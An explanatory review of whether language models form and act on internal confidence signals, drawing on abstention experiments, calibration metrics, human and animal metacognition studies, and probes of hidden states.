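# Do language models use their internal confidence to regulate what they do?

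## What it means for a model to use its confidence

Metacognition is the ability to assess one's own thinking and to act on that assessment. A student who notices that they haven't understood a chapter and rereads it is doing both. Psychologists have studied metacognition in people for decades. Much more recently, researchers have begun to ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have anything like it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) dates this interest to about 2023 and finds that the field still has no agreed definition. Much of this work concerns confidence. A model may have an internal state that varies with how likely its answer is to be right, and that state may or may not affect whether the model answers, checks its work, looks something up or asks for help.

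A model can state how confident it is and then not act on that confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 on exam questions, which they could answer or skip. The models also stated how confident they were. A right answer earned one point, skipping earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between a fraction of a point and 100 points, with the penalty stated in the prompt. When the penalty is 100, answering is worthwhile only for someone at least 99% sure, yet the models still answered almost everything. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, stated an average confidence of about 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. At penalties of ten or more, it made the choice its stated confidence implied only 19% of the time. Adding an instruction to use the confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

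Wang and colleagues then applied the best decision rule to the confidence figures outside the model. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from -0.688 to -0.004. The model's confidence figures were therefore good enough to avoid most of the loss, but it had not acted on them. However, abstaining from every question would have scored exactly 0, so most of the gain probably came from refusing a lot, and less from picking out the right answers. Several of the other models were also severely overconfident on this exam.

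### Monitoring and control

The terms for this kind of case come from research on human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides a thinking system into two levels. The object level does the task, such as retrieving a name, and the meta level holds a working model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an activity.

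Control alone gives a system no information, so a system also needs monitoring to control itself sensibly. Monitoring can exist without control. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power to change it. GPT-5-nano looks much like this mechanism in the penalty experiment.

For a language model, monitoring means assessing its own knowledge or performance, such as how likely an answer is to be right. Control means using that assessment to change what it does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for classifying the abilities of AI systems, also lists metacognitive monitoring and metacognitive control as separate abilities. The monitoring-control gap is how far a model's behavior falls short of what its confidence signal would allow; some papers call it the knowing-doing gap or the belief-action gap. None of this requires a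 language model to contain two physical levels. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues use a similar scheme, in which confidence forms and a policy then compares it with a threshold. They do not claim to know where in the network either step happens.

### Three links between a signal and a decision

A model uses its confidence if it contains a confidence signal, it reads that signal, and the signal causes its decision. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence.

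The confidence signal exists if some state inside the model varies with how likely its answer is to be right. There is no such signal if nothing in the model's internal activity or output ranks right answers above wrong ones better than chance. Passing this test shows little by itself, because a question's topic or length often indicates how hard it is. If an outsider could rank the answers at least as well from such surface cues, the signal still exists, but it gives no reason to credit the model with knowledge about itself.

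The model reads the signal if a later step of its computation takes that state as input, for instance to produce a stated confidence. Philosophers make the same distinction. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), an internal state represents something for a system only if it carries the information and the system can use it. The demanding form of reading is privileged access, meaning knowledge of one's own state that an observer who sees only the input could not have. It would count against privileged access if another model, shown the same text, could predict the reports just as well as the model that makes them, or if the reports did not change when a researcher altered the internal state they are supposed to describe.

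Finally, the signal causes the decision if changing the signal while keeping the question fixed changes what the model does in the expected direction. Correlation is not enough, because an obscure question may lower the signal and separately contain wording that tends to trigger an "I don't know". The causal claim fails if changing the signal doesn't change the decision, or if a random disturbance of the same size changes the decision just as much.

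A model can read its internal confidence signal without acting on it. GPT-5-nano may be an example, if its stated confidence did come from such a signal. A model can also act on a signal that it cannot report.

### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the numbers. These intermediate lists are the model's hidden states, or activations. The model converts the final list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The next token comes from this output distribution. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews evidence that hidden states contain information that the next-token predictions do not.

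A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states. To build one for confidence, they ask the model a set of questions, save the hidden state for each, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the mark from the state. If the probe also works on new questions, the states contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. If the probe fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

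*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) directly tests how much of what a probe reads also affects the model's behaviour. The experiment split hidden states into many small components, or features, and ranked them both by their weight in a probe and by their influence on the model's output. Deleting the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Many of the features a probe relies on therefore give researchers information about the model but play little or no part in what it does.

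A model's hidden states contain only information determined by the input and the model's fixed weights. *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that any probe result needs a baseline that tries to reproduce the same prediction from the input alone. Without one, a probe trained to predict whether the model will be right may only have learned to recognize topics the model tends to get wrong, such as minor chess tournaments.

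Researchers use steering to test whether a model's confidence causally affects its behaviour. They add a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs and observe how its behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the hidden states from 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average from 25 low-confidence ones, and scaled the difference to 3% of the usual size of a hidden state. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so that the difference would reflect confidence and not accuracy. Adding the vector changed how often the model abstained. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) groups the weaknesses of steering under effectiveness, faithfulness and selectivity. In particular, a vector meant to represent confidence may also represent other things, such as a plain inclination to answer.

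### Three ways of measuring confidence

Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the chosen answer. On a multiple-choice question with options 1 to 4, it is the probability of the digit the model picked. These probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers rescale them. In temperature scaling, they divide all the logits by one constant before converting them into probabilities, and choose the constant that brings confidence closest to accuracy on a separate set of questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues chose a constant of 4.1, which flattens the distribution considerably.

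Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked. A researcher can ask for a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase from a list, such as the ten that Kumaran and colleagues offered, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For many commercial models, it is the only measure of confidence outsiders can get. It can also carry almost no information. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 31B for numerical confidence on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and more than 98% of the replies were 100.

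A third measure is the output of a probe, a classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations. A probe can detect information that token probabilities and verbal reports may miss, but the model itself may never compute anything like the probe's output. Probes and token probabilities are therefore mainly evidence about whether a confidence signal exists. Verbal reports are evidence about whether the model reads that signal, though a model could also produce a plausible number from surface features of the question.

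### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives at 0.9 confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines this as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.0.

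Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.3. If it gets 54 of the first group and 12 of the second right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The AUROC of its confidence scores is 0.82. Of the 2,244 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,512, and the two tie in 660, which count half.

If the score were instead 0.66 for every question, calibration would still be perfect, because the model is right 66% of the time. But every pair would be a tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5 and the score would be useless for deciding which answers to hold back. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 0.6. Conversely, dividing every confidence score by ten ruins calibration but doesn't change the ranking.

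Measured AUROC scores fall between 0.5 (chance) and 1 (perfect). Yona and colleagues put the usual AUROC for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. Kumaran found 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and only 0.51 to 0.68 for verbal confidence, across four models and two question sets.

### When it pays to abstain

Let a right answer earn 1 point, abstaining 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p - (1 - p)L on average. That is more than zero exactly when

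p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold depends only on the penalty. When L is 0 it is 0 as well, and a model facing a test that takes nothing off for mistakes does best to answer everything. Read backwards, the formula gives the penalty that makes a chosen threshold t the right one, t / (1 - t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state such a threshold in their instructions: a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.)

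If L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. Of the 100 questions in the earlier example, the 60 at confidence 0.9 yield 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones, for a score of 54 - 18 = +36. The 40 at confidence 0.3 yield 12 right and 28 wrong, for a score of 12 - 84 = -72. A model that answers every question therefore scores -36, while a model that answers only the first 60 scores +36. The two models have identical monitoring, with the same AUROC, so the 72-point difference is due entirely to control.

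Good control cannot make up for poor monitoring. A model with the flat score of 0.66 that follows the rule perfectly will abstain on every question and score 0. Yona and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, in which the model is wrong 25% of the time and its confidence score is well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Given these figures, a developer could prefer a model that mostly answers without ignoring the confidence signal.

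### Why an abstention rate settles little

On the same 100 questions, with the same penalty of 3, three quite different models answer everything and lose 36 points:

| Model | Confidence it forms | Rule it follows | Answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative signal, right threshold | 0.9 on 60, 0.3 on 40 | answer above 0.75 | 60 | +36 |
| Flat signal, right threshold | 0.66 on all | answer above 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
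| Overconfident | 0.9 on all | answer above 0.75 | 100 | -36 |
| Threshold too low | 0.9 on 60, 0.3 on 40 | answer above 0.25 | 100 | -36 |
| Signal unused | 0.9 on 60, 0.3 on 40 | always answer | 100 | -36 |

The overconfident model has a monitoring problem, which a calibration check would detect. The other two losing models differ only in that one has a low threshold for answering and the other ignores its confidence signal, and they behave the same on these questions. Adding some questions at confidence 0.1 would separate them, because the model with the low threshold would start to abstain while the other would keep answering.

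Published results often leave these possibilities open. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far ten models favoured a token that begins an answer over one that begins an "I don't know", just before the first word of a reply. This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The paper calls this a failure of control, not of knowledge. However, the margin matched what the models went on to do 97.6% of the time, so it is very nearly the decision itself, and part of the problem may be a badly placed cut-off on an imperfect ranking. The paper's better evidence is that a small classifier trained on selected internal components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, so some useful information was apparently present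 earlier in the computation and lost before it could affect the margin.

The same caution applies to a result from medicine. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUROC of 0.98, while the model's written output caught only 45% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 53 points. This gap does not measure how much knowledge went unused, because an AUROC describes how well the probe ranks cases across all possible cut-offs, while a detection rate describes performance at one cut-off. The signal in this example concerns danger rather than confidence, but the form of the argument is common.

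Comparing how often a model abstains when its answer is right and when it is wrong helps show whether its decisions track correctness, which the overall abstention rate can't show. The four models Kumaran tested abstained on between 6% and 83% of the MMLU-Pro questions. On that exam and a second question set, all four abstained more often when their answer had been wrong, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so their decisions tracked correctness to some degree. High rates can also mislead. When Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, let 20 models keep or withdraw their answers, DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, even though it was mostly right on those tasks.

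Newer models decline more often. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%, so this rate is informative only alongside the model's accuracy.

It can be sensible for a model to almost never ask for help. In Cacioli's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at telling its wrong answers from its right ones, withdrawing the wrong ones 39 percentage points more often. On a separate task, it could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter, and it answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli classes this as monitoring without regulation. But the model scored 0.91 on that task, and a model that is right nine times in ten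 has little reason to give up half the credit for a hint.

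## How confidence was shown to guide people and animals

A person who declines to answer a question may not know the answer, may misjudge what they know, or may just be cautious. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, worked out how to tell these apart. In their model, a person finds the best answer they can, estimates the probability that it is right, and gives it only if the estimate reaches a threshold, the response criterion. Koriat and Goldsmith measured the three things that determine how well this works: whether the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, whether the person's decisions follow the estimates, and where the person sets the criterion.

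### People who may withhold an answer

In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took the same 60-question general-knowledge test twice. Some wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. The first time, they had to answer every question and rate how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, they earned one shekel for each right answer and could skip questions at no cost. Each wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten.

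To measure how well confidence ranked the answers, Koriat and Goldsmith used gamma, a rank correlation. Like the AUROC, it compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer, but it leaves out ties. If the right answer has the higher confidence in C pairs and the wrong answer in D pairs, then

gamma = (C - D) / (C + D).

Gamma runs from -1 to 1, with chance at 0. It tends to look more impressive than AUROC when people use only a few confidence levels, because many pairs are then tied. The earlier example of 100 answers at two confidence levels has an AUROC of 0.82 but a gamma of 0.91.

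The gamma correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.87 for the students who wrote their own answers and 0.68 for those who chose from options. The correlation between confidence and the decision to answer was higher, at 0.97 and 0.93 respectively. The students therefore relied on their confidence more than its accuracy warranted, presumably because they had no better guide. A single confidence threshold for each student correctly predicted 92% of the decisions about whether to answer.

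The students' threshold also rose with the penalty for a mistake. By the formula L / (1 + L), it should be 0.50 when a mistake costs one shekel and 0.91 when it costs ten. Their estimated thresholds averaged 0.61 and 0.84, so they raised it by less than the formula requires. By contrast, the language models that Wang and colleagues tested still answered almost every question when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points.

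Students who wrote their own answers got 47% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions, 76% of the answers they gave were right under the small penalty and 88% under the large one. But they also held back some right answers, so under the small penalty they correctly answered only 38% of all the questions.

In their second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith made confidence unreliable by giving 30 students a test that included "deceptive" questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. The gamma correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.26 on these questions, compared with 0.90 on ordinary ones. But the gamma between confidence and choosing to answer was still 0.88, and the confidence students required before answering was about the same for both kinds of question. Allowing students to skip questions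 raised their accuracy on the deceptive ones from 12% to only 21%, well short of the 50% needed to break even. On a set of ordinary and very hard questions that was just as difficult overall, accuracy rose from 11% to 63%.

These students' control worked but relied on poor monitoring, which is the opposite of GPT-5-nano's problem in the penalty experiment. The result also shows that people's decisions follow their confidence even when it poorly predicts whether they are right. It doesn't quite prove that confidence causes the decision, because "Sydney" coming to mind easily could produce both the confidence and the urge to answer.

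In real situations, people often have more options than answering or staying silent. *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism* (2020) gives the example of a witness who is asked the color of a hat and isn't sure enough to say "navy blue", but may still be able to say "dark" safely. A test that counts only refusals would miss this kind of control.

Asking people for their confidence can also change what they do. *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* reports that people who rate how well they have learned something then choose to restudy more of it. Similarly, in Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, students who answered every question and rated their confidence before taking the optional test used an average threshold of 0.75, while those who began with the optional test used 0.56. An experiment that always asks for confidence first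 may therefore make people look more selective than they normally are.

### Feelings of knowing and judgments of learning

People can also assess their knowledge before they have an answer. A feeling of knowing is the sense that something is in memory even though one can't recall it. To test its accuracy, researchers ask people how likely they are to recognize the missing answer and later show it to them among alternatives. People search their memory longer when the feeling is strong.

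Koriat (1993) argued that the feeling of knowing depends on how much relevant information comes to mind when people search their memory, whether or not that information is correct. He rejected an earlier theory that an internal monitor produces the feeling by checking directly whether the item is in storage. On his account, a person can have a useful sense of what they know without being able to inspect the memory itself.

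A judgment of learning is a person's prediction, made during or after study, of how likely they are to remember something later. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of someone who has memorized pairs of faces and names and rates how likely they are to recall each name when shown the face. These predictions are more accurate when people make them after a delay than immediately after study.

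Students seem to use such judgments to decide what to study. In 35 of 46 published experimental conditions, learners preferred to spend their time on the harder material. This is weak evidence that the judgments guide the choice, because difficult material could lower the judgment and separately take longer to learn. A better test changes the judgment without changing memory, which researchers can do by varying the loudness of spoken words. People expect to remember loud words better than quiet ones, although they recall both equally well, and they more often choose to restudy the quiet ones. Differences in learning can't explain that choice, but loudness might still affect it directly if people want to hear a faint word again.

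People show a mild form of the monitoring-control gap, in that their judgments and choices do not always draw on the same information. In *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, Schulz, Bröder and colleagues (2026) had people study 60 words that differed in two ways, such as how concrete and how emotional they were. Earlier experiments had shown that people combine several such cues when they rate how likely they are to remember a word, but Schulz and colleagues found that people combine them only to a limited extent when choosing what to restudy. One likely reason is that only the choice commits them to more study. Someone can give 40 of the 60 words low ratings without wanting to study all 40 again.

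### Effort as a source of confidence

*The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition* (Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson, 2006) showed that confidence can also follow from a decision instead of guiding it. Twenty students studied 60 pairs of Hebrew words for as long as they liked, and after each pair rated their chance of recalling the second word when shown the first. The pairs that students studied for longer than their median time got an average rating of 44%, compared with 68% for the others. If students had studied each pair until they felt sure of it, the pairs they studied for longer should have been rated at least as high as the others.

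Koriat and colleagues concluded that people take the effort they have made as a sign of difficulty. It was a good sign, since four months later the students recalled 11% of the quickly studied pairs and only 4% of the others. *Knowing by Doing* (Koriat, 2015) specifies that the cue is the feeling of effort, and that study time is only a stand-in for it. Alternatively, some pairs may have looked hard from the start, which would have both lowered the students' ratings and made them study longer. Controlling for other people's difficulty ratings weakened the correlation but didn't eliminate it, and Koriat and colleagues admit that they can't fully rule this explanation out.

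In a later experiment, some pairs were worth three points and others one. Students spent longer on the valuable pairs (4.2 seconds against 3.5) and gave them higher confidence ratings (67% against 63%), but they recalled 69% of both kinds. Among pairs of equal value, students still gave lower ratings to the ones they studied longer. Extra time therefore raised confidence when students chose to try harder, but lowered it when they needed the time because a pair was harder to learn.

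A correlation between low confidence and high effort does not show which caused the other. Likewise, a language model that writes a long chain of reasoning and ends up unsure may have reasoned at length because it was unsure, or the length of the reasoning may have lowered its confidence.

### Animals that can decline a test

Animals can't state their confidence, so researchers have studied it by letting them skip trials. In the 1990s, the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to report whether a tone was high or low, and gave it a third response that skipped the trial. The dolphin skipped most often when the tone was near the boundary between high and low. However, it could simply have learned to skip tones of a certain pitch.

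In 2001, Robert Hampton avoided this problem by testing memory, because an animal can't see or hear how hard a memory test is. Rhesus macaques saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials, they could decline the test and take a less preferred food. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (2020), a study of information seeking in an Arctic fox, the macaques remembered less after longer delays and declined more tests. When they could decline, they stayed accurate on the tests they took even after long delays.

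Kornell, Son and Terrace instead had monkeys bet on an answer they had already given. The monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After choosing, they touched one of two icons. The high-confidence icon gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence icon always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after right answers than after errors.

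Adam Kepecs and colleagues looked for a confidence signal in the brain in 2008. They trained rats to judge which of two odors dominated a mixture, and recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while the rats waited to learn whether they would get a reward. Many of the neurons fired in the pattern that a mathematical model of confidence predicted. When the reward was delayed, the rats were willing to wait longer for it after choices for which the model predicted higher confidence. The recordings did not show that the neurons caused the waiting.

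### Does the animal know that it is uncertain?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that such animals need not represent their own mental states. In his account, beliefs and desires vary in strength, so a macaque with a faint memory of a picture only weakly expects food from touching it and finds the smaller but certain reward more attractive. If two options are almost equally attractive, another mechanism may make the animal hesitate or look for more information. This explanation only requires the macaque to have mental states about pictures and food, not about its own memory.

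Smith and colleagues had already answered a simpler objection, that animals learn from rewards and penalties to avoid particular stimuli. They withheld feedback until the end of a block of trials and then gave it out of order, and a macaque still skipped the difficult trials. This result doesn't answer Carruthers's objection, because a weak expectation can guide a choice without the animal having learned which stimuli to avoid.

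Another reply is to make a weaker claim. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018) describes a "functional parallel" between the monkeys' behavior and people's ability to monitor their memory. If an internal state varies with the quality of a memory and controls whether the animal takes a test, it functions as monitoring, whether or not the animal has any concept of memory. This reply is reasonable when the question is about control, because even in Carruthers's explanation, an internal state of varying strength helps cause the decision. His objection applies to the further claim that the animal is aware of this state as its own uncertainty.

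### First-order and second-order models

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, also distinguish first-order from second-order accounts, but based on whether confidence comes from the same internal evidence as the choice. For Carruthers, the distinction depends on whether a mental state is about another mental state.

Suppose a person has to say whether some dots are moving left or right. Code the true direction d as -1 for left and 1 for right. The person's internal evidence X is d plus random noise with variance σ², and they answer "right" if X is above zero. In a first-order model, confidence depends on the same X. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

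confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(-2|X| / σ²)).

With σ = 1, evidence of X = 1 gives a confidence of 0.88, and X = 0 gives 0.50, the lowest possible value. Evidence favoring the other direction would also have changed the choice, so a first-order system can be unsure but can't conclude that it has probably just made a mistake. People often do conclude this, sometimes almost immediately after responding.

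In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, one piece of evidence drives a person's choice, and a correlated but not identical piece informs their confidence in it. The person judges their own choice much as they would judge the choice of someone else looking at the same screen. If their own view suggests "left" and the other person says "right", they may suspect a mistake, but they also take the other person's answer as some evidence for "right". In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence was still about 0.7 when the second piece of evidence was neutral, because the system that made the choice was usually right.

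They also consider an intermediate, "postdecisional" model, in which more evidence arrives after the choice.

| Model | Basis of confidence | Can it detect its own errors? | Is the action itself evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | The evidence behind the choice | No | No |
| Postdecisional | The same evidence plus later evidence | Yes | No |
| Second-order | Separate but correlated evidence, plus the action | Yes | Yes |

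As evidence gets clearer, people's confidence typically rises when they are right and falls when they are wrong. All three models of how confidence arises produce this well-known pattern, so finding it in a brain or a language model does little to show which one is right.

The models make different predictions about what happens when a person acts before rating their confidence. According to the second-order model, the action adds information, so ratings made after it should separate right answers from wrong ones better and be lower on average. The first-order model predicts neither change. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. Ratings made after the decision separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings made before it, and were somewhat lower, though not significantly. *Action information contributes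 to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) found better separation in both of its experiments and lower confidence in one.

This supports the second-order model more on how answers are ranked than on the level of confidence. Better ranking alone doesn't establish the second-order model, because people who rate their confidence later may also have had more time to process the evidence, as in the postdecisional model. The probability a language model assigns to its top-ranked answer is a first-order measure. That probability can be low, but no other answer has a higher one, so the model would need another source of information to recognize that its answer was probably wrong.

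### Ruling out simpler explanations

Researchers who study animals first had to exclude outside cues to difficulty. In the 2018 study of memory for order, monkeys declined the hard tests more often and were more accurate overall on the tests they chose than on those they were forced to take. An animal could show the same pattern without any sense of how good its memory is on a given trial, if it learned to recognize the hard tests and skip them. For example, if it gets 90% of easy tests and 60% of hard ones right, and there are equally many of each, skipping all the hard ones will give it a score of 90% on chosen tests and 75% on forced ones. It is fairer to compare chosen and forced tests of the same difficulty, as Hampton did by comparing them after the same delay.

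An animal might learn to decline after long delays, so experimenters included trials with no picture to remember. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024) reports that monkeys tended to decline these trials too. The review also notes that gorillas sometimes respond slightly differently from other great apes, perhaps because they mind physical effort more or are more confident. How often an animal declines therefore depends on its preferences as well as its memory.

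Researchers also came to expect the behavior to carry over to a new task, where cues learned in the old one no longer apply. Kornell, Son and Terrace first taught their monkeys to bet on perceptual judgments, and the monkeys then bet sensibly in the picture-memory task. Such transfer makes it less likely that an animal is following a rule about particular stimuli, though the two tasks might still share a cue, such as how long the animal took to respond.

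The most direct way to test whether confidence guides behavior is to interfere with the confidence signal. Fleming and Daw cite experiments in people, monkeys and rodents in which damaging or temporarily silencing part of the brain affected confidence and performance differently. In 2014, Armin Lak, Kepecs and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in rats. The rats judged odors as accurately as before, but the time they waited for a reward depended less on whether they had chosen correctly. The region was therefore necessary for using confidence to decide how long to wait. The experiment did not show that strengthening a confidence signal there would make a rat wait longer.

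## What probes find in hidden states, and what they cannot show

Like Kepecs and colleagues' recordings from rats, probes of language models can show that a confidence signal is present, but not that it affects behavior. Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, so most results come from small open models.

### Two early estimates

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models from the AI company Anthropic. They obtained one estimate of correctness, P(True), by prompting the models and another, P(IK), by training them.

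To measure P(True), researchers have a model answer a question, then show it the question and answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly lay near 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question also helped it judge one of them, though less so for long answers such as computer programs. P(True) doesn't require self-knowledge, because the model is checking a piece of text and has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote that text.

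P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels. P(IK) ranked new trivia questions well, but did worse on most other tasks unless its training included them. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

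| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration also suffered on new tasks. After training on trivia alone, the model gave uniformly low probabilities for passage completion.

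P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different data. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only model B got right. Model B's P(IK) averaged 0.477 on the questions that only it got right and 0.409 on those that only model A got right. P(IK) therefore reflects some information about the particular model, but the difference is only about 6 percentage points.

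Training P(IK) also changed the model's weights, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. The P(IK) result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the original model's hidden states already contained the prediction in a usable form.

### How to build a correctness probe

Researchers start by finding out what the model gets right. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, 5,848 medical questions from nine collections. A second model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, so the labels are specific to Gemma-3-4B's answers.

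The next step is to choose a layer and a token. Jafar and colleagues read the state at layer 17 for the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The state at the end of an answer contains more information, but some of it may be about the answer's length or wording.

The probe is often a logistic regression. If h is the hidden state, which is a list of 2,560 numbers in this model, the probe's estimate that the answer will be right is

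p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w · h + b))).

Here w contains a weight for each number in h, and w · h is the sum of each number times its weight. Training adjusts w and the constant b so that p is high for states that led to right answers and low for the others.

Finally, the researchers test the probe on new questions. They usually train one probe per layer, and the best of 30 layers can look good by luck. *LUMOS* (2026) therefore chose the layer on one set of questions and reported its score on another. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, describe a competition's example probe for which the layer was not chosen on separate data. Its reported accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 55.2% when the layer was chosen on separate data and an average of 50.1% across layers.

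### Probes on reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer, and often keep checking an intermediate answer after reaching it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states predict which intermediate answers are right. They divided each chain at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new attempt. Another model found the answer in each piece and marked it right or wrong. Their probe, a small neural network, read the last layer's state at the end of each piece.

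For a version of Meta's Llama 8B trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on school maths, 0.84 on the harder MATH problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. It was also well calibrated on MATH, with an average gap of 0.03 between its confidence and the share of right answers. Its 79% accuracy on MATH is less impressive, because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always guessing "right" would have been about 77% accurate.

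Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model's reasoning early, at the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above 0.85. The model wrote about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a probe threshold of 0.8 at a similar length.

They conclude that the model contains information about correctness that it does not fully use. The savings do show that the model often kept writing when a probe could have stopped it safely. The model might still partly use the signal, for instance by checking less when the signal is strong, but the experiment didn't test this.

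### How well probes transfer

Probes usually do better on tasks similar to their training data. Zhang and colleagues' MATH probe scored 0.83 on school maths but 0.63 on logic puzzles. On a set of harder competition problems, it still ranked answers fairly well, at 0.76, but its average calibration error rose to 0.28. A developer who relied on its percentages to decide when to stop the model on those problems would often have stopped at wrong answers.

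Even within one subject, transfer can be poor. Jafar and colleagues' medical probes had an average AUROC of 0.624 on the collection they were trained on and 0.558 on other medical collections. For reading comprehension, the averages were 0.759 and 0.709. Transfer between the two subjects was at chance, with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.489.

Some of this failure came from the probes, not the hidden states. When Jafar and colleagues trained a probe on eight medical collections and tested it on the ninth, the average AUROC was 0.627. It rose to 0.678 when the probe used only a random 250 of the 2,560 numbers in each state. The probe that used all 2,560 had apparently learned details of its training questions that didn't apply elsewhere.

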